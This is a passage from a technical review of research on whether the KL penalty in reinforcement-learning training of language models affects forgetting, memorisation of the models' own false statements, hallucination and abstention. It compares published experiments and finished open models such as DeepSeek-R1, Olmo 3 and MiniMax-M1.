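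KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The amount the weights changed explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in the small network.

This finding weakens the objection about maths prompts. If drift on the new task reliably accompanies drift elsewhere, a penalty on maths problems could protect facts about people. Shenfeld and colleagues also cite earlier work on human preferences in which the KL penalty helped reduce forgetting. In their own experiments, they measured forward KL, with the original model first. The standard penalty uses reverse KL, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, at 93%.

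But they ran their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. They attribute the limited forgetting to the policy learning from its own answers. Each update shifts probability among outputs that the policy already finds fairly likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have written. To test this, they tried a version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the policy's own correct answers. It retained old skills about as well as GRPO did.

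They also prove, for an idealised set of policies, that this kind of training converges on the perfect policy closest to the starting model. Dymetman is still right that the objective scores all perfect policies equally, but the path that training takes can lead to the nearest one. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which isn't generally true of neural networks. If abstaining scores zero, no perfect policy abstains on the training questions, so training removes abstention there even if it reaches the nearest one.

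Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about learning from the policy's own answers. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and measured accuracy on tasks outside the training. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, are typical:

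| Trained on | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but setting it to zero produced a similar balance of gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models also forgot much less under supervised fine-tuning when they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports no large drop in performance on image tasks after removing the penalty.

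Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Their correlation of 0.52 means that a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost nothing on other tasks when they trained it on Countdown with GRPO, despite a divergence of 70.6, but it lost 26 points when they trained it on instruction following with supervised fine-tuning, which produced a smaller divergence of 61.1. Divergence may predict forgetting well among runs on one task but poorly across tasks, in which case no fixed amount of divergence is safe in general.

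Training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget once the new behaviour was far enough from anything it already did. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, reports that a large pretrained model and a method that restricts weight changes were also necessary to avoid forgetting. Luo and colleagues found serious forgetting with reinforcement learning on their newer tasks, and argue that earlier studies missed it because they tested on old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining. Li and colleagues report that after training, with or without the standard KL penalty, their models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before.

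Model size may help, since *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models lost less helpfulness and safety as their divergence grew. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds for the largest models, which also tend to be trained with much longer reinforcement learning than in these experiments.

The forgetting studies also measure the loss of facts better than the loss of abstention. In Chen and colleagues' version of MMLU, the model must choose one of four options, none of which is "I don't know". A model could stop abstaining altogether and lose no points on that test, while giving far more false answers on one like PersonQA.

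## What happens when only the KL penalty is switched on or off?

Most of the forgetting studies count the right answers a model loses. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tracked the false statements models learn during reinforcement learning, and repeated part of the experiment with a KL penalty. It appears to be the only published on/off test that tracks false statements of fact in text. Other on/off tests have measured general ability or, in models that read images, how often they report objects that aren't there.

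### How a model can learn its own false statements

Atmakuru and Goyal illustrate the risk of an outcome-only reward with a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after claiming in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall. The model retracts both claims before answering, but training still makes them more likely. Trying a wrong idea and dropping it is useful in maths, but on a question that only needs a fact from memory, it mostly adds false statements.

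Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, four from the Qwen3 family (4 to 30 billion parameters) and two from the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo-3-7B-Think and OLMoE-1B-7B). They trained each model separately on two datasets, using 3,609 questions from each and holding back another 1,000. QuALITY has questions about articles and short books. The models went through an extra round of pretraining on these texts and then had to answer from memory. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, many of which the models could probably answer already.

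The main runs used GRPO without a KL penalty and went like this:

1. The model trained for one epoch (one pass through the questions), writing eight answers to each question. Atmakuru and Goyal saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints along the way.
2. For each question that had drawn both right and wrong answers, they picked one right answer at random. GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in its reasoning, checking against the original text for QuALITY and against the web for TriviaQA.
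3. GPT-4.1-mini turned the false statement into a multiple-choice question, with three other plausible options.
4. Every checkpoint answered that question. Choosing the false statement counted as recalling it.

The memorization score compares recall before and after the model trained on the statement:

$$
m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_p,h)
$$

Here $h$ is the false statement, $M_p$ is the last checkpoint before the model trained on it, and $M_T$ is the final checkpoint. The value of $a$ is 1 if a checkpoint chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose checkpoint 2 doesn't choose a false statement, the model then trains on it, and four of the six later checkpoints choose it. The score is 4/6 − 0, or 0.67. A statement that every checkpoint chooses scores zero. The average score over all the statements is the rise in recall, in percentage points.

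### Rewarded, penalised and held-out statements

The results depend strongly on whether training rewarded the answer containing the statement. The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a version of the test where "None of the above" replaced one of the invented options.

| Where the false statement came from | Memorization score, QuALITY | Memorization score, TriviaQA | Change in choosing "None of the above", QuALITY | Change in choosing "None of the above", TriviaQA |
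|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training question, right final answer | 5.66 | 4.01 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Training question, wrong final answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |
| Held-out question | 0.47 | −0.13 | +1.1 | −1.2 |

Across both datasets, recall of rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the models' statements about held-out questions. Statements from wrong answers are a more convincing comparison, because they also come from training questions. Recall rose only where the reward was favourable, so repetition during training alone can't explain the rise. The rise also persisted through a second epoch.

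On QuALITY, the models chose the false statement about 74% of the time just before training on it and about 79% afterwards, a modest rise compared with the starting rate. That high starting rate isn't surprising, since the model was about to write the statement itself and the other options were made up. But it means that most of the false belief, if "belief" is the right word, existed before the update that Atmakuru and Goyal say caused the increase.

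In some cases the model did seem to swap a fact for a falsehood. Atmakuru and Goyal examined 200 of the TriviaQA questions and found that 39 included the true fact among the options. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the truth in 27 of these and the falsehood in 8. After one epoch, it chose the truth in 15 and the falsehood in 14. The sample is small, but this shift is the study's clearest sign of lost knowledge.

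On TriviaQA, where the models often corrected themselves, retracted and unretracted statements scored about the same. Their scores differed by at most 0.18 points in any model, and by less than 0.1 points on average. The whole answer shares one advantage, so a later "no, that's wrong" doesn't exempt the earlier statement from it.

False statements from harder questions generally had higher scores. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's normalisation causes this. A right answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in eight, but 0.38 if seven in eight are right, so a false statement in it gets seven times the reinforcement in the first case. This training is useful in maths because the model can learn a method from rare successes on hard questions, but the only right answer to a factual question may be a lucky guess.

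For rewarded statements, the models chose "None of the above" less often, by an average of 7.23 points. On held-out questions the average change was only 0.07 points, with individual models moving by up to 5 points in either direction. The models became less willing to reject the falsehoods they had been rewarded for, but showed no consistent loss of caution elsewhere. This effect could therefore help explain o3's higher attempt rate on PersonQA only where the benchmark's questions overlap with subjects that came up in training.

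After two epochs, the models' accuracy on the held-out questions had also risen, by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 points on TriviaQA. A model can evidently become more accurate while learning some of its own mistakes, which is at least compatible with o3 giving both more right answers and more false ones than o1.

### Adding a penalty of 0.001

Atmakuru and Goyal then repeated the QuALITY experiment with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the value used for DeepSeek-R1. These are the memorization scores for rewarded false statements:

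| Model | Coefficient 0.001 | No penalty | Change relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.13 | 5.85 | −12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.34 | 6.14 | −13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.01 | 5.52 | −9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.58 | 4.44 | +3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 4.61 | 5.11 | −10% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.15 | 6.88 | −11% |
| Average | 5.14 | 5.66 | −9% |

On average, the KL penalty lowered the score by 0.52 points, or about 9%. The change for any one model is weak evidence, because switching from GRPO to PPO also raised some scores and lowered others, by up to 0.53 points. But the penalty probably has a small real benefit, since the score fell by a similar amount in five of the six cases.

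The penalty left more than nine tenths of the memorization in place, even though the test favoured it in one respect. Luo and colleagues' objection about measuring drift on the wrong prompts hardly applies here, because the training questions were factual and the penalty covered the sentences that contained the false statements.

However, 0.001 is a very weak penalty and in theory should do little to offset a reward of this size. The experiment is good evidence that the small penalties in current reasoning recipes wouldn't prevent this kind of learning, but it gives almost no information about whether a coefficient of 0.04 or 0.5 would.

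The ablation has other gaps:

- It covers one dataset and one epoch. Atmakuru and Goyal left out TriviaQA because each set of false statements there cost about $35 to build. The QuALITY models also wrote short reasoning with little backtracking, so nobody has tested the penalty on the long, self-correcting kind that o3 presumably uses.
- Each run produces its own reasoning, so the scores with and without the penalty presumably come from different false statements.
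- Atmakuru and Goyal don't report how much the penalised models learned. If the penalty slowed all learning by a tenth, the false statements would have no special protection.
- They also don't report the "None of the above" test for the penalised models, so the effect of the penalty on abstention is unknown.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false statement from a list doesn't mean a model would produce it unprompted. In the runs without a penalty, they also measured the probability of the false statement given only the original question. This probability jumped after the update and stayed high, which suggests the effect isn't just a product of the multiple-choice format. A hallucination rate on ordinary questions would be better evidence, but the study doesn't include one.

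### Reasoning scores and general benchmarks

Switching only the KL penalty on or off has a less one-sided effect on general ability. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, on 20,000 questions from mathematics, science and chart-reading datasets. After GRPO training without the KL penalty, the model scored 64.1 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, compared with 60.5 with the penalty and 57.8 before training. On the similar MathVerse test, the corresponding scores were 38.9, 37.5 and 35.0.

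The MathVista figures appear to be each run's best score, so they don't show what happened later. The model without the penalty learned faster and led for most of the run, but then its score began to fall while the penalised model kept improving. On MMStar and MMMU, two broader tests of understanding images, the penalised model consistently scored higher. Hong and colleagues show these results only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

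Hong and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised model drifted too far and lost earlier knowledge. This is plausible for the general benchmarks but fits the MathVista decline less well, since the model was still being trained on mathematical reasoning. Unstable training could produce both results, and scores did fluctuate more without the penalty. The study used a single small model, and neither general benchmark measures false recall or abstention.

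Their remedy is to vary the penalty within a run. For a right answer to a question that the model gets wrong a share $d$ of the time, they multiply the coefficient by

$$
f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}
$$

This change leaves the KL penalty in full on wrong answers and reduces it on correct ones, more so when the question is harder. A correct answer gets 91% of the penalty if seven of eight attempts succeeded, but 29% if only one did. With this change, the model scored 66.1 on MathVista and 40.1 on MathVerse, higher than with a uniform penalty or none. When a second change that discourages long wrong answers was added, the model scored 48.9 on MMMU, compared with 47.6 for the original model.

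This works for mathematical reasoning but could be a bad choice for factual questions. It loosens the penalty most on rare right answers to hard questions, the same answers whose false statements Atmakuru and Goyal's models memorized most. Nobody seems to have tried the two together.

*Retaining by Doing* has the broadest on/off comparison for text-only models, and Chen and colleagues mostly found little difference. Their coefficient of 0.05 was fifty times Atmakuru and Goyal's, so the result is more informative about moderate penalties. But they measured forgetting as an average over different tasks, including mathematics and two sets of safety tests. For a model trained on instruction following, a five-point fall on MMLU alone would lower that average by only one point, so a modest loss of factual knowledge could easily go unnoticed.

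### A large effect on object hallucination

The biggest difference on any hallucination measure comes from Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven image-question datasets, one after another, using GRPO with either a KL coefficient of 0.01 or no KL penalty. They then tested it on three benchmarks not used in training: MMMU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and POPE (which asks whether particular objects are in a picture). They ran each benchmark twice, once with a chain of thought and once with direct answers.

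| Test | Answer format | Original model | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Chain of thought | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU | Direct | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Chain of thought | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Direct | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE | Chain of thought | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE | Direct | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

When the models reasoned before answering, dropping the penalty lowered the POPE score by 14 points. When they answered directly, the model without the penalty did better than the other two, so it had clearly not lost the ability to recognise objects. Something in its reasoning led it to wrong answers that it would have avoided by answering directly.

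The pattern is similar but much weaker on MMLU-Pro, with a loss of 3 points when the model reasoned and no difference when it didn't. Of the three tests, MMLU-Pro comes closest to measuring factual knowledge, so this result suggests that the model kept its factual knowledge without the penalty.

The 14 points shouldn't all be attributed to weaker anchoring, because removing the penalty also made training unstable. On the last three datasets, Lai and colleagues had to restart training several times from earlier checkpoints before it converged, so the final model comes from whichever attempt succeeded. Its average score on the seven training datasets was almost the same as the penalised model's, 59.5 compared with 60.0, so the damage didn't show in the tasks it had trained on. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly helps keep training stable and isn't the main reason that reinforcement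 learning preserves earlier skills.

The penalty also didn't guarantee good results. Lai and colleagues trained another copy of the model with ReMax, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the same KL coefficient of 0.01. Its MMLU-Pro score with a chain of thought fell from 47.5 to 35.4, a far bigger drop than with GRPO and no penalty, so the choice of algorithm mattered more here than the KL term.

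*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which also works with images, supports the point about stability. Its training runs easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that this may be peculiar to its spatial-reasoning questions. If it isn't, comparing a zero coefficient with a tiny one could show a large difference in hallucination mostly because one run was collapsing, rather than because of how closely the policy stayed to the original model.

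### When a weaker penalty lowers the hallucination rate

All of these experiments rewarded correct answers. When the reward is for avoiding errors, loosening the KL penalty can have the opposite effect on hallucination. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on ordinary user requests. A response earned a reward of 1 if retrieved web pages contradicted none of its claims and 0 otherwise, so an admission of ignorance also earned 1.

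With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to give very short answers, which contain little that could be false. Its hallucination rate fell, but so did its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality. With a coefficient of 0.003, its answers stayed informative and it still hallucinated less than the original model.

The policy made fewer false claims under the weaker penalty because it could move further in the direction the reward favoured. In the earlier experiments the reward favoured whatever reasoning had preceded a right answer, while here it favoured saying less. Whether a given KL coefficient helps or harms factual reliability therefore depends on the reward.

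The comparison has no run with the KL coefficient set to zero, and the results appear only in a chart. The coefficient that works seems to depend on the model. Chen, Asai and colleagues settled on 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, whose AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9. They also stopped training early if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which would have limited drift at any coefficient.

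### The experiment that would answer the question

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of several KL coefficients, including zero, that reports abstention or hallucination rates on SimpleQA, TriviaQA or PopQA (a set of short questions about both well-known and obscure subjects). Atmakuru and Goyal measured false statements, but at only one weak coefficient. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured hallucination and abstention, but they used an unusual reward and never trained without the KL penalty. The other existing tests did not measure hallucination or abstention.

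The missing experiment wouldn't need much hardware, since Atmakuru and Goyal ran most of their models on two GPUs. A useful version would start every run from the same model, use the same questions in the same order, and vary only the KL coefficient, for example 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.5. The lower values cover current recipes, and the highest is strong enough that, in theory, it should preserve much of the model's abstention. The reference model would have to stay fixed throughout.

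Each coefficient would be tested with two sets of training questions, one with only maths and one that mixes in factual questions. The maths runs would show whether a penalty on maths text preserves facts that are not in the training questions. The mixed runs would show how much the penalty helps when the reward depends directly on factual answers. With three random seeds for each combination, this comes to 36 runs.

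Every checkpoint should answer the same factual questions twice, once with permission to say "I don't know" and once with an instruction to guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues used this pair of prompts on PopQA. Accuracy when the model must guess shows what it can still recall, and the prompt that permits "I don't know" shows how often it declines to answer. SimpleQA can only detect differences of about 2 points or more between two models, so detecting an effect as small as the half point in Atmakuru and Goyal's ablation would take more questions or more runs.

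A strong penalty also slows learning, and a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps would therefore overstate how well the penalty prevents forgetting. It is fairer to compare checkpoints with the same maths score, even if some took twice as long to reach it.

If forced-guess accuracy falls as the KL coefficient shrinks, the penalty was preserving the model's knowledge. If forced-guess accuracy stays level but the model attempts more questions and gives more false answers, the penalty was preserving its tendency to abstain. If neither forced-guess accuracy nor the attempt rate changes until the coefficient is large enough to lower maths scores, then dropping the small penalties in current recipes is probably not what makes reasoning models hallucinate.

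The researchers should also measure how far each policy moves from the original model, on both maths and factual prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicts forgetting, but say they don't know why a larger shift disrupts earlier knowledge. If runs at the same distance hallucinate equally often regardless of their KL coefficient, stopping training sooner would protect factual accuracy just as well as a KL penalty.

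## How did factual accuracy change in open models trained with and without the penalty?

Until someone runs that experiment, the next best evidence comes from finished models whose KL settings are public. They differ in data, size and reward as well as in the penalty, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect. But the comparison can rule out strong versions of the guess about o3. Dropping the penalty isn't necessary for the harm if a model that kept it still became less truthful, and it isn't sufficient if a model that dropped it lost no accuracy.

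### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained R1 with a weak KL penalty. R1 is usually compared with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that shares its pretrained base.

Two papers make this comparison and reach opposite conclusions. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) concludes that training models to reason makes them hallucinate more. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that R1 answers more factual questions correctly than V3.

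| Test | What counts as a success | V3 | R1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A truthful answer to a question that invites a misconception | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA | A truthful answer to a question in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval-QA | Picking the correct one of two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
| SimpleQA | A correct answer from memory | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao, Liu and colleagues |
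| TriviaQA | A correct answer from memory | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao, Liu and colleagues |

Both papers tested nominally the same two models, so the disagreement must come mostly from the tests. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because R1 trails by about 8 points on both TruthfulQA (817 questions) and HalluQA (450 questions), where the margins of error for a difference between two models are about 5 and 6.5 points.

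Yao, Liu and colleagues report only accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, so their figures don't separate false answers from abstentions. If V3 declined some questions that R1 guessed at, R1 could have given both more right answers and more false ones than V3, as o3 did compared with o1.

Abstaining lowers a model's score less on TruthfulQA, which counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful. A model that began answering more often could therefore score lower without losing any knowledge. R1's better recall and lower truthfulness are both consistent with that change, but neither paper reports how often the two models declined to answer.

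The HaluEval-QA result is harder to believe. R1 barely beat the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, yet it recalled the answers to 79% of TriviaQA questions without being given any options. The answer format may be part of the problem. Li and Ng told the models to put the final answer between special tags, and a model that ran out of space or ignored the tags would presumably have scored nothing.

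Li and Ng also read 200 of the questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong on this test. Most of R1's errors started with a mistake in its reasoning. In the next most common type of error, R1 reasoned correctly but then gave a different final answer. They suspect the outcome-only reward is the cause. But the sample excludes questions that V3 got wrong, so it can't show how often reasoning helped R1 answer those.

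Tests of long-form answers give some support to the pessimistic view. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, cites tests in which R1 hallucinated more than the models it was compared with.

R1 may therefore have become less truthful even though it was trained with the penalty, but its recall of short facts apparently improved. It is a weak counterexample to the guess about o3, because the penalty did little to hold R1 near its original model. The coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek kept refreshing the reference model.

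Li and Ng's table also shows OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beating its chat counterpart, GPT-4o, on all three tests, by 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, 2.9 on HalluQA and 7.6 on HaluEval-QA. Only the last gap is clearly larger than sampling error. The result agrees with OpenAI's system cards, but it isn't evidence for or against the KL penalty, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 was trained with one.

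### Distilled models

The models with the lowest scores in the table were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made them by distillation, fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, 11.6% on HaluEval-QA and 3.1% on HalluQA. Li and Ng compare it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 36.7%, 38.4% and 32.0%.

This comparison is unfair to distillation. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so some of the gap probably existed before distillation. The model's HaluEval-QA score of 11.6% also suggests a formatting failure, because random guessing would produce that score if only about 23% of its answers were readable.

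Yao, Liu and colleagues provide fairer pairs, in which each distilled model appears beside the base model they list for it. The figures are accuracy over all questions:

| Distilled model | Base model | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1%, 5.2% | 64.3%, 58.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7%, 7.4% | 64.1%, 63.0% |
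| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2%, 3.9% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9%, 16.9% | 74.1%, 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8%, 5.2% | 60.6%, 62.3% |

Most of the losses here are modest, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost a quarter of its TriviaQA accuracy. That is still much smaller than the gap on TruthfulQA in Li and Ng's table, where it scores two thirds lower than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

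PopQA scores show the same difference between the 7B model and a larger one. At 32 billion parameters, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.7% for the Qwen distillation and 28.0% for Qwen2.5. At 7 billion parameters, where the distillation was based on the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, the scores are 12.8% and 21.5%.

Distillation alone can reduce recall of facts, so the damage does not require reinforcement learning or the removal of its KL penalty. The result is still consistent with the broader idea that training reduces factual recall when nothing keeps a model close to its starting point, because these models were trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which also has no KL penalty.

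Reinforcement learning also makes little difference to factual accuracy at 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 23.2%, 29.6% and 23.7% on TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and HalluQA. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained without it, scored 19.7%, 33.5% and 26.9%. Both models write long chains of thought, and whatever lowers their scores seems to accompany that style of answering, regardless of how they learned it.

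### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

The effect of training without a penalty is easier to see in Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI published scores for each training stage. Olmo 3's Think models reason at length before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues describe a penalty-free reinforcement learning algorithm for the Think models, and presumably used it for the Instruct models too.

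These are the accuracies on PopQA:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 32B | 33.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% | −5.1 |
| Think 7B | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | −1.0 |
| Instruct 32B | 23.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% | −3.5 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% | −6.6 |

All four models lost accuracy during reinforcement learning. Chance probably doesn't explain the drops, because PopQA scores typically varied by only about 0.16 points between repeated runs. Of all the results from finished models, this pattern best fits the guess about the KL penalty. DPO raised the score each time, and its objective includes a pull towards the starting model. But the DPO and reinforcement learning stages also used different data and had different goals, so these results don't show that the pull caused the difference.

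The drop in accuracy doesn't keep growing in step with training, as it might if steady drift were the cause. When Ettinger and colleagues continued the Think 32B run from 750 steps to 2,300, PopQA fell by only one more point, to 30.9%. The model was still changing a great deal over that stretch, as its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%.

A model's PopQA score can also fall without any loss of knowledge. The scoring method appears to give credit if the correct answer is anywhere in the final response, so a model that learned to answer more briefly, or to name one candidate instead of three, would lose points. Abstaining more often would also lower the score, and Ettinger and colleagues don't report abstentions separately from false answers. The Think 32B model's safety score rose from 65.3% after DPO to 83.6% at the end of the longer run,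 so a general increase in refusals is possible.

By contrast, MMLU scores rose from 85.2% after DPO to 86.4% after the longer run for Think 32B, and from 74.8% to 77.8% for Think 7B. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do well by recognising answers it couldn't produce unprompted. Reasoning also helps with many of the questions.

On a subset of SimpleQA with search tools available, the Instruct models' scores fell by about half a point after reinforcement learning, from 85.3% to 84.7% for the larger model and from 79.8% to 79.3% for the smaller one. This test would almost completely hide a loss of recall, because the models could look up answers.

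Rewards rose steadily during reinforcement learning, which supports Ettinger and colleagues' claim that training stays stable without the penalty. But they don't report a second run with the penalty, so the drops in PopQA accuracy could be caused by removing it or by reinforcement learning in general.

### MiniMax-M1

MiniMax-M1 was also trained without a KL penalty, and its factual recall held steady over the only part of training that has scores from both the start and the end. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes two versions, named for the maximum number of tokens they can write. The 40K version is an intermediate stage of the 80K version's training. From the 40K version to the 80K version, SimpleQA accuracy went from 17.9% to 18.5%, a change well within sampling error, while AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 83.3% to 86.0%.

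MiniMax shifted this later phase towards harder mathematics and programming, which might be expected to reduce factual accuracy. But its full reinforcement-learning mix also included factual questions with known answers, graded by a reward model, and these may have helped the model retain facts. The result shows that further unpenalised training doesn't always reduce factual accuracy. The effect of the first phase is unknown, because the paper gives no SimpleQA score from before reinforcement learning. A score for the older MiniMax-Text-01 wouldn't be a reliable baseline, since MiniMax pretrained that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens before starting reinforcement learning.

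The same paper lists DeepSeek-R1 at 30.1% on SimpleQA, but R1's lead over MiniMax-M1 is not evidence that the penalty preserves accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored only 11.0%, and gaps this wide mostly reflect differences in pretraining. Comparing two versions of R1 is a little more informative. The May 2025 update scored 27.8%, about 2 points below the original, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 79.8% to 91.4%.

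Magistral can't add to this evidence, because Mistral's reported tests cover mathematics, code and science.

### Complete and shortened training pipelines

Yao, Liu and colleagues propose that the important difference between models is instead whether they learned to reason from written examples before reinforcement learning began. They compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and used Qwen3-32B to grade the answers.

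All four models that had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The five distilled models lost accuracy on average. So did the three trained by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model:

| Model | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7%, 5.9% | 64.1%, 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9%, 1.8% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
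| DeepMath-Zero | 5.3%, 5.9% | 54.5%, 34.4% |

The DAPO and MiMo recipes have no KL penalty, so the accuracy losses in these models are consistent with the guess about o3. The losses could also have several other explanations, since these models skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained on a narrow range of problems. Olmo 3 Think also had no penalty, but it started reinforcement learning after two other stages and lost only 1 to 5 points on PopQA. The tests are different, but the contrast with MiMo's 30-point fall suggests that a model's state at the start of reinforcement learning matters a good deal.

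The evidence that a complete pipeline reduces hallucination is weaker than "four out of four" suggests. The Qwen3-32B pair is the same model with its reasoning mode switched on or off, so the difference reflects reasoning at test time, not training. The R1 pair compares two models trained from the same base. For GLM-4-Z1-9B, the researchers used a chat model as the comparison because the developer hadn't released the actual starting point. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA.

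Yao, Liu and colleagues then looked at how the models go wrong. In "flaw repetition", a model repeats the same mistaken reasoning, sometimes until it runs out of space and gives no answer. In "think-answer mismatch", a model reaches one answer in its reasoning and then states another. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, one distilled model reached the expected answer, Freddie Keppard, in its reasoning but gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

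Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, 14.7% showed flaw repetition and 4.3% showed a mismatch, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. These faults can't account for all of DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop in accuracy. It got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so at most about 12.5% of all questions involved either fault. Still, some of the lost accuracy is not hallucination in the usual sense, because a model stuck in a loop may never state a false answer.

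The paper's calibration results are more relevant to abstention, because a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy is less likely to decline the right questions. The researchers asked each question ten times and treated the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. They then measured the gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is a perfect match. This error rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, and it fell by 0.026 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Models with different types of training sometimes ended with similar errors, such as 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

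The claim that some models' internal states also lost information about whether their answers would be right needs better evidence. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict this from a model's internal state. Nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a mistake in the table. One of the nine is 15.5%, but reversing the output of a yes-or-no classifier with that accuracy would make it right 84.5% of the time.

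Yao, Liu and colleagues also checked whether models that changed more hallucinated more. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed over a hundred times as much from its base model as DeepMath-Zero's did, yet its accuracy rose while DeepMath-Zero's fell. This counts against a simple link between the size of the weight change and the loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be a much better predictor of forgetting.

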